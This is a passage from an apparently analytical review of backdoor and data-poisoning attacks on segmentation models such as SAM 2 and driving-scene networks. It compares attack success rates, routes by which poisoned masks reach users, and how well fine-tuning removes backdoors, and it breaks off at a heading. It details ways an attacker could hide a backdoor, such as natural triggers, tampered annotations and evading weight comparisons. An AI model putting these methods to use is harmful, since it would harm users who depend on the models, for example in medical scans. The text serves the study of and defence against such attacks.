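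Making an object vanish is easier than replacing it with a chosen shape. When the attacker wanted a circle in the centre of the frame, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.0% with points, 38.0% with boxes and 14.7% with masks. These figures are average IoUs with the circle, so they are not comparable with the share of empty frames. They are also hard to interpret without a clean model's score, because a correct mask of an object in the middle of the frame would partly overlap the circle even without a backdoor.

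### Triggers in more realistic conditions

In the main tests, the trigger was present in every frame of the video, including the one the user prompted. In practice, a trigger might come into view halfway through. SAM 2's memory of earlier frames could then help it keep tracking the object, or the empty masks could enter the memory and cause it to keep missing the object after the trigger has gone. The experiments do not show which would happen.

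The team also tried ordinary objects as triggers. A leaf gave an ASR of 93.7% with point prompts, a traffic cone 91.3% and a baseball 92.2%. Such a trigger would be hard to recognise as an attack. But the team generated the objects digitally and inserted them into existing videos, so the results do not show how well a real traffic cone would work under varying light and at different distances.

A separate test simulated some of those conditions using the BadNets patch. The table shows the conditions that changed the result most.

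| Change to the trigger or frame | Point | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 93.1% | 42.7% |
| Three quarters of the trigger covered | 68.1% | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Trigger at half size | 76.4% | 75.9% | 36.3% |
| Motion blur on part of the frame | 73.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 98.0% | 96.8% | 76.1% |

The attack weakens when the trigger is small, blurred or mostly hidden, but still succeeds in most frames with point and box prompts. Oddly, it seems to improve under heavy compression. Compression damages the whole picture, so it could be causing some of the empty masks on its own. The team gives no results for a clean model on the same degraded frames, which are needed to tell the two causes apart.

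The first row also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. Its setup appears to be the same as in the main experiment, but the ASR with a mask prompt is 42.7% instead of 48.3%. Differences of a few percentage points between triggers or settings may therefore mean nothing.

### Models that others have already customised

An attacker need not start from Meta's weights. They can take a good customised model, add a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this on four models derived from SAM 2:

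- MedSAM2 is for medical images and video. It chooses which earlier images to keep in memory by how confident the model was about them and how much they differ.
- BioSAM2 is a biomedical version whose developers fine-tuned the image encoder and mask decoder.
- EdgeTAM is a smaller version that can run on a phone.
- SAM2Long changes how SAM 2 uses its memory in long videos.

The backdoor worked on all four models. On DAVIS, with the BadNets patch, EdgeTAM reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.2% with point prompts and 92.1% with box prompts. SAM2Long reached 92.3% and 86.5%, respectively, with the Blended trigger. With mask prompts, MedSAM2 reached 59.3% with the BadNets patch, and BioSAM2 reached 88.6% with the Blended trigger, compared with 66.1% for SAM 2 itself. The protection a mask prompt gives therefore depends on the model.

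The team tested all four models on DAVIS and LVOS, which contain videos of everyday scenes, so the results are further from hospital use than the names of the medical models suggest. They show that the designs of MedSAM2 and BioSAM2 can hold a backdoor, but not that a backdoored version would remain accurate on medical scans, which an attacker would need to attract hospitals. Fine-tuning on everyday video might itself damage these models' medical abilities, and the team did not check for that.

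Nothing in the method is specific to everyday scenes, so a more capable attacker could plausibly extend the attack to medicine by training on medical video. This has not been tested.

### What the backdoor costs on ordinary video

Zhang, Sun and colleagues call their model's accuracy on clean frames competitive, and in one case "close to the clean model". The next table compares the clean model with the four backdoored ones, giving the range across the four triggers. J&F is the average of IoU and a contour accuracy score.

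| Dataset and prompt | IoU, clean model | IoU, backdoored | J&F, clean model | J&F, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS, point | 0.642 | 0.556–0.596 | 0.526 | 0.377–0.411 |
| DAVIS, box | 0.902 | 0.844–0.852 | 0.729 | 0.580–0.586 |
| DAVIS, mask | 0.909 | 0.892–0.895 | 0.740 | 0.640–0.643 |
| LVOS, point | 0.610 | 0.573–0.591 | 0.474 | 0.432–0.441 |
| LVOS, box | 0.897 | 0.840–0.875 | 0.711 | 0.629–0.664 |
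| LVOS, mask | 0.912 | 0.891–0.920 | 0.829 | 0.827–0.830 |

The claim holds for mask prompts on LVOS, where there is no consistent loss, but it is hard to defend for DAVIS. With point prompts, IoU falls by 0.046 to 0.086, and J&F falls by 22% to 28% of its original value. With box prompts, J&F falls by about 20%.

J&F falls further than IoU because the contour score drops most. If J&F is a plain average of IoU and the contour score, as in the paper's formula, the contour score with box prompts on DAVIS drops from about 0.56 to 0.32. The backdoored model still covers most of the right area, but its outlines are much less exact. This may not matter for counting cars, but it could for measuring a tumour or guiding a surgical tool.

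Most of the paper's comparisons are between BadVSFM and ordinary poisoning, and BadVSFM does well in them. With point prompts on DAVIS, the Blended trigger gives an IoU of 0.589 under ordinary poisoning and 0.596 under BadVSFM. But a user wants to know how the model compares with a clean one, and comparing it with another poisoned model doesn't help with that.

Part of the accuracy loss may come from the poisoned training examples, or from fine-tuning on a small set of videos, rather than from the backdoor itself. Ordinary poisoning planted almost no backdoor, yet it lowered accuracy on DAVIS slightly more than BadVSFM did with three of the four triggers, and slightly less with the fourth, FIBA.

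Separating these causes requires knowing how the team made the clean model, which their main table labels only "Clean". If it is SAM 2 as Meta released it, fine-tuning on the same videos without poisoning might also have lowered the scores. If it is a version the team fine-tuned on clean video, poisoning is the more likely cause.

Further training can make a backdoored model more accurate than the clean one. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a backdoored model further on clean video as an attempted defence, its IoU with point prompts rose to 0.784, far above the clean model's 0.642. They acknowledge as a limitation that clean performance can vary with the prompt, the trigger and the dataset.

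### Whether a user would notice

A user who downloads a customised model usually lacks the clean version that these experiments use for comparison. The user has the base model, the accuracy the publisher claims, and perhaps a few labelled images of their own.

Comparing a customised model with its base model helps only if the base model already does the task well. Someone who found a customised version of SAM 2 less accurate than the original on everyday video would have no reason to use it, with or without a backdoor. But people download customised models mainly for tasks on which the base model fails. Fine-tuning raised SAM 3's Dice score on multiple sclerosis lesions from 0.181 to 0.869. If a backdoor had reduced the second score to 0.82, the user would still see a large improvement and have no way of knowing that a version without the backdoor would have done slightly better.

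The publisher's score is a weak check for backdoors, because the attacker can measure the backdoored model on clean images and publish the true result. The user's measurements will then match it.

Published scores for other models are more independent, but they vary too much for a small drop to stand out. On CAMO, the backdoored adapter scored 0.02 below the clean one. SAM-Adapter scored 0.029 below the best specialised model of the time, a gap that would not suggest tampering. In the tests of SAM 3 on materials in photographs, two clean models, one fine-tuned with LoRA and the other fully fine-tuned, differed by 0.036 in Dice score.

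The number of labelled images also limits how precisely the user can measure the model's accuracy. Suppose a model's IoU has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, an invented but plausible figure. With 30 images, the average has a standard error of 0.25/√30, or about 0.046, which is as large as the smallest loss on DAVIS with point prompts. A user who measured 0.60 could not tell whether the model's true average was 0.60 or 0.64. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.008, but few users have that many labelled images.

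Users are more likely to notice a problem if they measure the accuracy of the contours, which BadVSFM degrades most. But this would not show that a backdoor was the cause. Honest fine-tuning can also make contours less accurate, as it did in the SAM 3 experiment on brain scans, so a user would more likely blame poor training.

To get a fair comparison, the user could train a clean version themselves. For a single organ, this may take only ten labelled training scans and a few hours on one processor, but the result might be good enough that the user wouldn't need the download. For a broad model that needs tens of thousands of labelled images, training a clean version would take as much work as the user was trying to avoid.

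Access to the publisher's training data would also help, because others could repeat the fine-tuning and compare the results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that developers in many fields release only the weights because their training videos are private or commercially valuable. An attacker can give the same reason for withholding the data, and users are accustomed to accepting it.

Users can compare the supposedly frozen weights with Meta's without any labelled images. This would expose a publisher who used BadVSFM but claimed to have trained only the decoder, because the attack also changes SAM 2's image encoder. An attacker can avoid this by saying that they fine-tuned the encoder too, which BioSAM2's developers did for legitimate reasons. An attacker who used BadSAM would pass the check without lying about the method, because BadSAM leaves SAM's encoder unchanged.

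## When the training data are poisoned and the user fine-tunes honestly

A user who distrusts downloaded weights can fine-tune a model themselves, but they still need images and masks, and often get some of them from other people. An attacker can supply part of that data without touching the training, and the user may then unknowingly build a backdoor into the model through ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks of this kind have changed the labels of more than 90% of the targeted pixels in driving scenes. Two research teams report opposite results on SAM 2. All five attacks in a 2026 test barely worked on ADE20K, a varied set of everyday scenes.

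### Relabelling a region instead of an image

An attacker who poisons a segmentation model edits part of each mask instead of changing one label per image. *ConSeg* (2025), which introduces one such attack, lists this as one reason segmentation models are harder to backdoor. The attack usually has to change the model's prediction at every pixel of the victim class, the class the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

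Most of the labels in a poisoned image stay correct. Suppose cars fill 5% of each street scene, and the attacker relabels the cars as road in 10% of the scenes. Only 0.5% of pixel labels are then wrong, whereas poisoning 10% of a classifier's images makes 10% of its labels wrong. The correct labels in each poisoned image also train the model to segment the rest of the picture normally when the trigger is present.

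The user's training minimises the total error over all the images. Zhang, Tian and colleagues write this as two sums:

L(θ) = Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ(M<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> ℓ(M<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y′)

θ is the model's weights, M<sub>θ</sub>(x) is its output on image x, y is the correct mask, and ℓ is the error on one image. The second sum covers the images x′ that contain the trigger, with their edited masks y′. Only the attacker knows which images belong to which sum. The user trains on all of them in the same way, so the training looks normal.

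The formula also shows why the attacker needs a trigger. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task, is lowest when the predicted probabilities for a group of pixels that the model cannot tell apart match the share of each label in that group. If 10% of cars are labelled "road" but look like any other car, the model should give them a 10% probability of being road and still label them as cars. If a trigger marks those 10%, the model can distinguish them from the other cars and predict "road" for them.

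The attack therefore depends on the model learning to detect the trigger. This fits the earlier SAM 2 example, in which ordinary poisoning failed and the image encoder hardly separated triggered frames from clean ones.

### Attacks from 2021 to 2025

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained three models on the 150-class ADE20K dataset. In one attack they gave every poisoned image the same mask, taken from an unrelated road scene. On images with the trigger, a black line, the models reproduced that mask at 97% to 99% of pixels. In a more selective attack they altered nearly 20% of the training images and relabelled only the people, as palm trees. The models then labelled 78% to 83% of the person pixels in triggered images as palm trees, which untampered models never did. When the trigger was a wall already in the picture, the rate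 was 72% to 76%.

Later attacks changed what the trigger is and where it goes. FIBA, the medical-image trigger mentioned earlier, takes coarse patterns from another picture but keeps the original image's phase information, which largely determines where edges lie, so the masks still fit. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) puts the trigger outside the victim object, which works because these models use a pixel's surroundings to classify it. Brosch and Maag (2026) explain in *RePAIR* that one version places the trigger close to the victim, and another also gives random labels to some other pixels so that the model relies more on the wider scene. The object-free attack, also from 2023, puts the trigger on an object and varies the object during training, so the attacker can later choose a victim by choosing where to put the trigger. *ConSeg* uses a natural object, such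 as a motorcycle, as the trigger. It relabels the victim and scatters a few pixels of related classes inside the false region to strengthen the association with the new class.

### BadSeg on driving scenes

In *Poisoning the Pixels* (March 2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues point out that these earlier attacks mostly made objects disappear into the background. Their framework, BadSeg, covers four kinds of change between classes. They tested it on three segmentation models using BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 labelled images. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR, here the share of victim pixels that the model assigns to the attacker's class) and each backdoored model's mean IoU on clean images. The column headings give the untampered models' IoU.

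| Change | ASR | ConvNeXt-T (0.632) | PSPNet (0.589) | DeepLabV3 (0.606) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object: car to person | 0.91–0.94 | 0.627 | 0.505 | 0.574 |
| Object to background: car to road | 0.91–0.94 | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Background to object: road to car | 0.96–0.98 | 0.626 | 0.498 | 0.587 |
| Background to background: pavement to road | 0.91–0.93 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.574 |

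The team describes the clean scores as comparable to those of untampered models. That is true of ConvNeXt-T, which they used for most of their experiments. But PSPNet lost 0.08 to 0.10 in three of the four attacks, a drop that a careful user might notice.

Turning road into car has the highest attack success rate (ASR), but this rate is measured only in the region where the false car should appear, so a model that also marked cars all around that region would score the same.

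BadSeg prepares the poisoned data in three stages:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the user's model, on similar images. They don't need to know the user's exact model.
2. They use the surrogate to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity from a list of options.
3. They average the surrogate's internal features over all the pixels of each class, measure the distance between these averages, and pick a victim class and a target class that lie close together.

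The surrogate's design makes little difference to the choice of classes. When the team ranked all pairs of classes by distance, the rankings from any two of the three models had a correlation of at least 0.78.

Optimising the trigger seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Attack success rates for the four trigger shapes were within 0.03 of one another, and some options the optimiser did not pick did slightly better than those it picked. For two of the four attacks, the main results match settings other than the ones listed as optimal. Position had a clearer effect. In the car-to-road attack, the success rate was 0.94 with the trigger at the centre of the car, 0.89 elsewhere on the car, and 0.70 off the car. In the car-to-person attack, it was still 0.90 with the trigger off the car.

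### One car, or only red cars

Two variants limit when the backdoor operates. In the single-instance attack, the model mislabels only the car that carries the trigger. With one target in the picture, the ASR was 0.89 for car to person and 0.91 for car to road. In the car-to-road attack, mean IoU on everything except the targeted car was 0.642, against 0.646 on clean images. If the other cars had been mislabelled too, the average over the dataset's 19 classes would probably have dropped by several hundredths, so the attack seems not to have affected them.

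The conditional attack requires both a trigger and a property of the object. Zhang, Tian and colleagues used red cars and obtained ASRs of 0.95 to 0.99 for car to person and 0.90 to 0.92 for car to road. They do not separately report how often the trigger correctly has no effect on cars of other colours, so the evidence that the condition works is weaker than the evidence that the trigger works.

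The team suggests that an attacker could print a trigger and stick it on a parked car, where a passing vehicle's camera would see it. They did not report testing a printed trigger.

### Why cars are easier victims than trains

The victim class affects the result far more than the target class. When the team turned various objects into road, the ASR was 0.94 for cars, about 0.8 for bicycles and buses, 0.75 for people and 0.73 for trucks. It was 0.41 for riders and motorcycles and only 0.01 for trains. With cars as the victim, the ASR stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 across 11 background classes used as targets, including sky, which looks nothing like a car.

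Zhang, Tian and colleagues give two reasons: trains are rare in the dataset, and the attack works better when the model represents the victim and the target similarly. Car and road are the second-closest pair. The evidence for rarity is stronger. An attacker can poison only images that contain the victim, and the model needs enough of them to learn both the object and the exception. The steady results for cars suggest that similarity adds little once the victim is common. Comparing victims cannot separate the two causes well, because the model's features for trains and riders are also far from those of most other classes.

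Poisoning 5% of the training images was enough to produce ASRs of 0.85 to 0.93 across the six kinds of attack. The main results are identical to those the team lists for a 20% poisoning rate, so they presumably come from that rate. The attacks also worked on three transformer-based models, with ASRs from 0.89 to 0.98.

### Opposite results on SAM 2

A version of BadSeg for SAM-type models distorts, erases or invents masks. Its attack success rates were 0.913 for distorted masks, 0.908 for erased ones and 0.917 for invented ones. Zhang, Tian and colleagues write that the attack preserves the model's usefulness, but they report no accuracy on clean images in either the main table or the appendix.

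The table sets this experiment beside the failed attempts at ordinary poisoning by Zhang, Sun and colleagues.

| | Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ordinary poisoning | Zhang, Tian and colleagues, BadSeg for SAM |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0–4.0% | 91–92% |
| Model | SAM 2, "base-plus" size | SAM 2, a lightweight size |
| Data | Video of everyday scenes | Still photographs, mainly of chemistry experiments |
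| Trigger | Four standard designs | Chosen with a surrogate model |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | Not stated |
| Parts trained | Not listed, but evidently including the image encoder | Not stated |
| User prompt | Point, box and mask | Not stated |
| What counts as success | A completely empty mask | Not defined for SAM |
| Clean model's ASR | 0–2.1% | Not given |
| Accuracy on clean images | Given for each prompt | Not given |

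Much of the gap could come from different definitions of success, because a definition that requires an empty mask counts a nearly erased object as a failure. But after ordinary poisoning, SAM 2's attention maps looked almost the same with and without the trigger, so a large hidden effect is unlikely in that experiment.

The trigger's position may also have mattered. The standard patch sat in a corner of the frame, usually away from the object, and BadSeg's tests on cars show that moving the trigger off the object can weaken an attack. Position cannot be the whole explanation, because WaNet and FIBA, two of the four standard triggers, alter the entire frame and also failed.

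A third possibility is that the BadSeg experiment gave SAM 2 weaker prompts, or none. In the video tests, even a single click was enough to defeat ordinary poisoning. BadSAM, the attack on camouflage adapters, fits this explanation because its adapters work without a user prompt. The attacker did nothing except train them on a mixture of clean and altered images, so an honest user who trained the same adapters on the same data would probably have planted the backdoor too. If prompts protect SAM-type models, someone who customises one for an unattended production line is at greater risk than someone who clicks on each object.

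The BadSeg figures also lack a baseline. Most of the photographs show materials in transparent vessels, and even an untampered SAM 2 might often draw a distorted mask or miss the material in these images. Without the untampered model's score on the same measure, there is no way to tell how much of the 91% the backdoor caused.

The failure of ordinary poisoning is much better documented than its success, at least for SAM 2 prompted with points, boxes or masks. Neither experiment explains the other's result. Settling the question would require training the same SAM 2 on both kinds of poisoned data and scoring it with both measures, alongside a clean model.

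### Attacks that work on one dataset and fail on another

Independent tests of the attacks on conventional segmentation models have also given mixed results. To test their repair method on backdoored models, Brosch and Maag repeated several published attacks, poisoning 10% of the training images. The next table gives the ASR before any repair. It also includes versions of earlier attacks that Zhang, Tian and colleagues built for comparison with BadSeg on BDD100K. The attacks make the models label people as background on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that mostly show one main object, and cars as road on the other three datasets.

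| Attack | BDD100K, ConvNeXt-T | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer | PASCAL VOC, DeepLabV3+ | PASCAL VOC, SegFormer | ADE20K, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor | 18% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Influencer, two versions | 83% (one figure) | 89–97% | 26–29% | 12–15% | 5–7% | 2–3% |
| Object-free | 79% | 61% | 45% | 99.7% | 98% | 2% |
| ConSeg | – | 86% | 89% | 16% | 7% | 3–5% |
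| BadSeg | 94% | 95% | 87% | 92% | 96% | 2–3% |

The Influencer attack shows most clearly that results depend on the model. On the same street scenes, it changed the predictions for nearly all the car pixels in DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, but for just over a quarter in SegFormer, a transformer. BadSeg was the most consistent attack but, like the others, it failed on ADE20K.

Brosch and Maag conclude that none of the attacks established a meaningful backdoor on ADE20K. They give no score for an untampered model there, so even the 2% to 5% may include ordinary mistakes. Their result seems to contradict the 78% to 83% that Li and colleagues reported on the same dataset, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else. Li and colleagues turned people into palm trees, used older models and poisoned about twice the share of images. Brosch and Maag did not repeat that attack.

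ADE20K has 150 classes and many kinds of scene, whereas driving datasets show similar streets from a similar camera position. A trigger may be easier to learn when little else changes from image to image, though neither team tested this.

Some of the numbers are open to question. Brosch and Maag attribute the 99.7% on PASCAL VOC to ConSeg in their text, but their table lists it under the object-free attack. If the text is right, the two attacks are in the wrong rows of the table. The hidden backdoor's 18% was reported by a team presenting a rival method, and may reflect a poor reproduction of the attack.

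The repeated attacks were not always well hidden, either. A clean SegFormer had a mean IoU of 80.5% on Cityscapes, while the eight backdoored versions averaged 75.8%. The worst of them scored only 48.3%, so a user would be unlikely to accept it, whatever its ASR.

### How poisoned data reach the user

According to Li and colleagues, users cannot fully check training samples from the internet or outside companies. Combining many public datasets limits what any one contributor can do. Medical SAM3 was trained on 33, so the average dataset supplied about 3% of the images, less than the smallest poisoned share that Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested on driving scenes.

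In a small training set, by contrast, one poisoned image can make up a large share of the data. If someone fine-tunes a LoRA on ten scans and one of them comes from an attacker, the poisoning rate is 10%. The experiments above all used datasets of well over a thousand images, so they do not show whether a single bad scan could plant a backdoor.

Poisoned images can look almost identical to the originals. With BadSeg's triggers, the two score above 0.98 on SSIM, a similarity scale on which identical images score 1. But the mask has to be wrong, and anyone who lays it over the image can see, for example, a car labelled as road. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, a user who inspects 60 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1%, the chance is 45%. The user might still mistake a poisoned mask for an annotation error, since human annotators miss objects too.

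An outside annotator usually receives the images and returns only masks, so they cannot add a sticker or a black line, but they can use something already in the pictures as a trigger. In the experiment with walls as triggers, the attacker edited only the masks, as a dishonest annotator could. ConSeg's success rates of 86% and 89% on street scenes also suggest that natural triggers can work well.

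Natural triggers can make an attack easier to detect, because they also appear in ordinary test images and lower the model's accuracy there. When Li and colleagues trained models to label the whole picture as wall whenever it contained a wall, accuracy on the normal test set fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. When the models were trained to change only person to palm tree, it fell by about 1 point. The user would see these drops only if someone other than the attacker had labelled the test images, because an annotator who also supplied the test masks could have made the same changes there, and the model would appear to be correct.

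Masks drawn by another model provide a third route. Annotators often start from a model's suggestions because correcting them is faster than drawing from scratch, as the three doctors in the COSMOS study found with SAM. If the labelling model has a backdoor that erases objects, its empty masks can become training labels for the next model without the attacker handling the user's data. The trigger would have to appear in enough of the images, so the attacker would need to plant some or choose a common object as the trigger. A person checking the masks might catch the errors, although a missing outline is easier to overlook than a crooked one. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested this route.

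### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who only wants to make the model worse can leave out the trigger. Scattered errors in a minority of masks do limited damage, for the same reason that labelling 10% of cars as road without a trigger does not change the model's prediction. The errors matter most near the edges of objects, where predictions are already uncertain and a few wrong labels can make the model misclassify a pixel.

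The failed backdoors on SAM 2 give some idea of the harm. Using box prompts on the DAVIS videos, Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured a J&F of 0.573 to 0.589 after ordinary poisoning, compared with 0.729 for the clean model. As explained earlier, the fine-tuning itself may account for part of that gap.

Consistent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because the model learns to reproduce them. Suppose an annotator outlines every round tumour that is 40 pixels wide as a circle 36 pixels wide. A model that reproduces this error perfectly will underestimate the tumour's area by 19%, but its Dice score against the true outline will be about 0.90. If the user tests it against other masks by the same annotator, the score will be 1.

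## What a fine-tuned model inherits from its base

A user with clean images and carefully checked masks may still start from a base model that someone has tampered with. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could remove a backdoor. In published tests on segmentation models, it has removed almost all of a backdoor, about half, or none. Some newer attacks take effect only after the user adapts the model, although they have not been shown to work on segmentation. Even an untampered base passes on a weakness, because attackers can use SAM's public weights to design images that also fool private models derived from it.

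### Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Three research teams have tested whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. Each planted backdoors in segmentation models, then trained those models for ten more passes over a small, clean part of the original dataset. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested BadSeg and three earlier attacks on driving scenes, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested BadVSFM, their attack on SAM 2. The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) changed with the amount of clean data.

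| Attack | No fine-tuning | 1% of the data | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeg, car to road | 94% | 91% | 62% | 53% |
| BadSeg, road to car | 98% | 98% | 72% | 58% |
| Influencer | 83% | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| Object-free | 79% | 76% | 49% | 31% |
| BadVSFM, point prompt | 93.0% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| BadVSFM, box prompt | 92.2% | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| BadVSFM, mask prompt | 48.3% | 49.3% | 44.4% | 44.1% |

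On driving scenes, fine-tuning on 1% of the data barely weakened the attacks, while fine-tuning on 10% cut their success rates by roughly 40% to 60%. The model with the car-to-road backdoor still labelled more than half of the triggered car pixels as road. Zhang, Tian and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images after fine-tuning, so any loss of accuracy that accompanied this partial improvement is unknown.

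On SAM 2, fine-tuning did not weaken the attack with point or box prompts, and with 10% clean data the attack became slightly stronger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues write that the attack success rate also rose with mask prompts, but their table shows that it fell by 4.2 percentage points. That fall may be chance, since two apparently identical BadVSFM experiments differed by 5.6 points with mask prompts.

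Different definitions of success cannot explain why BadVSFM survived better. A frame with an empty mask has lost all of the object's pixels, so BadVSFM would score at least as high if success were measured as the average share of pixels lost per frame.

Fine-tuning also made the backdoored SAM 2 look better to a user who prompts with points, raising IoU on clean frames from 0.556 to 0.784. An empty mask scores zero when the object is visible, so the model could have returned empty masks in at most about 22% of those clean frames. The ASR of 97.8% therefore reflects a response to the trigger rather than a general failure to draw masks.

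With box prompts, the same training lowered IoU from 0.852 to 0.804. The outlines also became much less exact, with the contour score falling from about 0.32 to 0.17 by the same estimate as before.

### One attack on three models

Brosch and Maag tested fine-tuning with 10% clean data, about 300 images, on models trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. They included BadSeg, so readers can compare their results with those of Zhang, Tian and colleagues, who used ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K. Each cell gives the values before and after fine-tuning. The last row averages all eight attacks that Brosch and Maag tested, including four not shown here.

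| Measure | ConvNeXt-T | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, car to road | 94% → 53% | 95% → 13% | 87% → 86% |
| ASR, car to person | 94% → 49% | 97% → 82% | 86% → 85% |
| ASR, road to car | 98% → 58% | 97% → 86% | 94% → 90% |
| ASR, pavement to road | 93% → 56% | 97% → 98% | 95% → 95% |
| Mean IoU, clean images | Not reported | 73% → 38% | 76% → 73% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly half the car-to-road backdoor's strength in one model, most of it in another and almost none in the third. On DeepLabV3+, it also nearly removed two older attacks, cutting one version of Influencer from 97% to 12% and the object-free attack from 61% to 6%. But ConSeg, which uses a natural object as its trigger, remained at 85%. On SegFormer, no attack fell by more than five percentage points, and one version of Influencer rose from 29% to 35%.

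DeepLabV3+ lost so much accuracy that fine-tuning can hardly count as a cure. A clean version had a mean IoU of 78.7%, but the best of the eight fine-tuned models reached only about 56%. A user who got that result would probably discard the model.

The low attack success rates (ASR) also do not show that the fine-tuned DeepLabV3+ recognised cars again. ASR counts only the car pixels that the model labels as road, so it falls just as far if a badly damaged model labels them as building instead. Brosch and Maag's accuracy measure for triggered images leaves out the victim pixels, so it cannot distinguish recovery from a new mistake.

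Fine-tuning on 300 clean images from the same dataset would not normally halve a model's accuracy, which suggests that the training settings suited DeepLabV3+ badly. Brosch and Maag tested fine-tuning as a baseline for their own repair method. A user who adjusted the settings might preserve more accuracy but remove less of the backdoor.

### Why the results differ

Clean fine-tuning minimises only the error on clean images, which is the first of the two sums in the earlier formula for poisoned training. No training image contains the trigger, so this sum does not penalise the model for its response to the trigger. If fine-tuning weakens the backdoor, it does so as a by-product of changes that improve the model's output on clean images.

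Suppose s(θ) is the strength of the backdoor in a model with weights θ, and fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ. The new strength is then approximately

s(θ + Δ) ≈ s(θ) + ∇s(θ) · Δ

Here ∇s(θ) is the direction of weight change that would strengthen the backdoor fastest. Because Δ results from training to reduce errors on clean images, the second term can be negative, close to zero or positive. The approximation fails for large Δ, but it explains why the same procedure can weaken a backdoor in one model and strengthen it in another.

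How much fine-tuning weakens a backdoor should also depend on how far the weights move. If each update uses the same number of images, ten passes over 10% of a dataset involve ten times as many updates as ten passes over 1%, so the experiments on driving scenes cannot separate the effect of extra images from that of extra training. A user with few images could train for longer, at the risk of overfitting, but the experiments do not show whether that would weaken a backdoor.

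The changes in accuracy suggest that fine-tuning changed DeepLabV3+ much more than SegFormer, which would fit DeepLabV3+'s larger drops in ASR. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some attacks survived almost unchanged on DeepLabV3+. Zhang, Tian and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that segmentation models mix the features they use for the trigger with those for ordinary images, which lets the backdoor survive changes to the weights.

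Fine-tuning changed the backdoored SAM 2, since its accuracy with point prompts rose so much. Perhaps most of the change that improved accuracy was in the mask decoder. BadVSFM works mainly through the image encoder, and training on clean frames does not penalise the encoder's response to triggered ones. Measuring how much each part changed would test this, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report this measurement.

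### Fine-tuning for a different task

In all three studies, the clean images came from the dataset the researchers had used to plant the backdoor, and the task stayed the same. Most users customise a model for a different task, so these results are only an indirect guide to what will happen when they do.

Adapting a conventional segmentation model to a new task usually requires a new final layer, because the classes are different. If a user adapts a driving model to outline organs, a backdoor that made the model label cars as road can no longer do so, because the new model has no road class. The earlier layers may still react to the trigger, but the effect on the new classes is hard to predict. SAM has no fixed classes, so a backdoor that makes it return empty masks could in principle affect any kind of object, including a tumour.

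A user who trains only the mask decoder or a learned prompt leaves any backdoor in the image encoder unchanged. When the trigger appears, a newly trained decoder might not return an empty mask, but it would still receive an embedding that contains little information about the object.

Adapters and LoRA can change what the encoder computes, so they might weaken a backdoor in the base model. But they leave the original weights unchanged, so removing a separate LoRA file restores the base model and any backdoor in it. Full fine-tuning can also leave parts of the base largely intact. Medical SAM3 restricts how much the encoder's early layers change, and in a tampered base this would help preserve any part of the backdoor in those layers.

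Users also cannot directly check whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, because they do not know the trigger. Higher accuracy on clean images does not show that the backdoor is gone, since accuracy rose on SAM 2 with point prompts while the backdoor remained.

### BadBone: a backdoor that needs a learned prompt

In the attacks described so far, the backdoor already works when the attacker releases the model. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to work only after the user has trained a learned prompt. Its experiments are on image classification, not segmentation.

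In these experiments, the user keeps the base model frozen and trains a border of pixels to add to every image. A fixed list gives some of the model's existing outputs new meanings, so the output for "goldfish" might now stand for "automobile". Training adjusts the border until the frozen model produces the right outputs for the new task.

The attacker supplies only the base model and cannot influence how the user trains the prompt, so they simulate that step. They train a prompt on images similar to the user's, then hold it fixed and train the base model to give the attacker's chosen label when both the prompt and the trigger are present. They also train the model on clean images, which keeps it accurate on its original task and the new one. The attacker repeats the two steps so that the base model and the simulated prompt adapt to each other.

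Yang and colleagues tested the attack on three classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The new tasks were recognising everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and types of land in satellite images (EuroSAT). The attacker and the user trained on separate halves of each task's training images. The table gives the results for one of the classifiers, ResNet50, after the user had trained a prompt.

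| Task | ASR, clean base | ASR, backdoored base | Accuracy, clean base | Accuracy, backdoored base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| SVHN | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| EuroSAT | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The backdoored base is far more accurate on the user's task because the attacker has already trained it on similar images, so someone who tried both bases would choose the backdoored one. The tampering lowers accuracy on the original task, ImageNet, from 76% to 72%. A user could notice this by repeating the standard ImageNet test, but might accept the loss for a large gain on their own task.

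The attack also worked when the user placed the learned prompt differently from the attacker. On ResNet18, a smaller classifier, the attack success rate was still 97.3% when the attacker used a border prompt to prepare the backdoor and the user trained a patch at a fixed position inside the image. Preparing a backdoored ResNet18 took about 11.5 hours on one data-centre processor.

### Whether BadBone is really dormant

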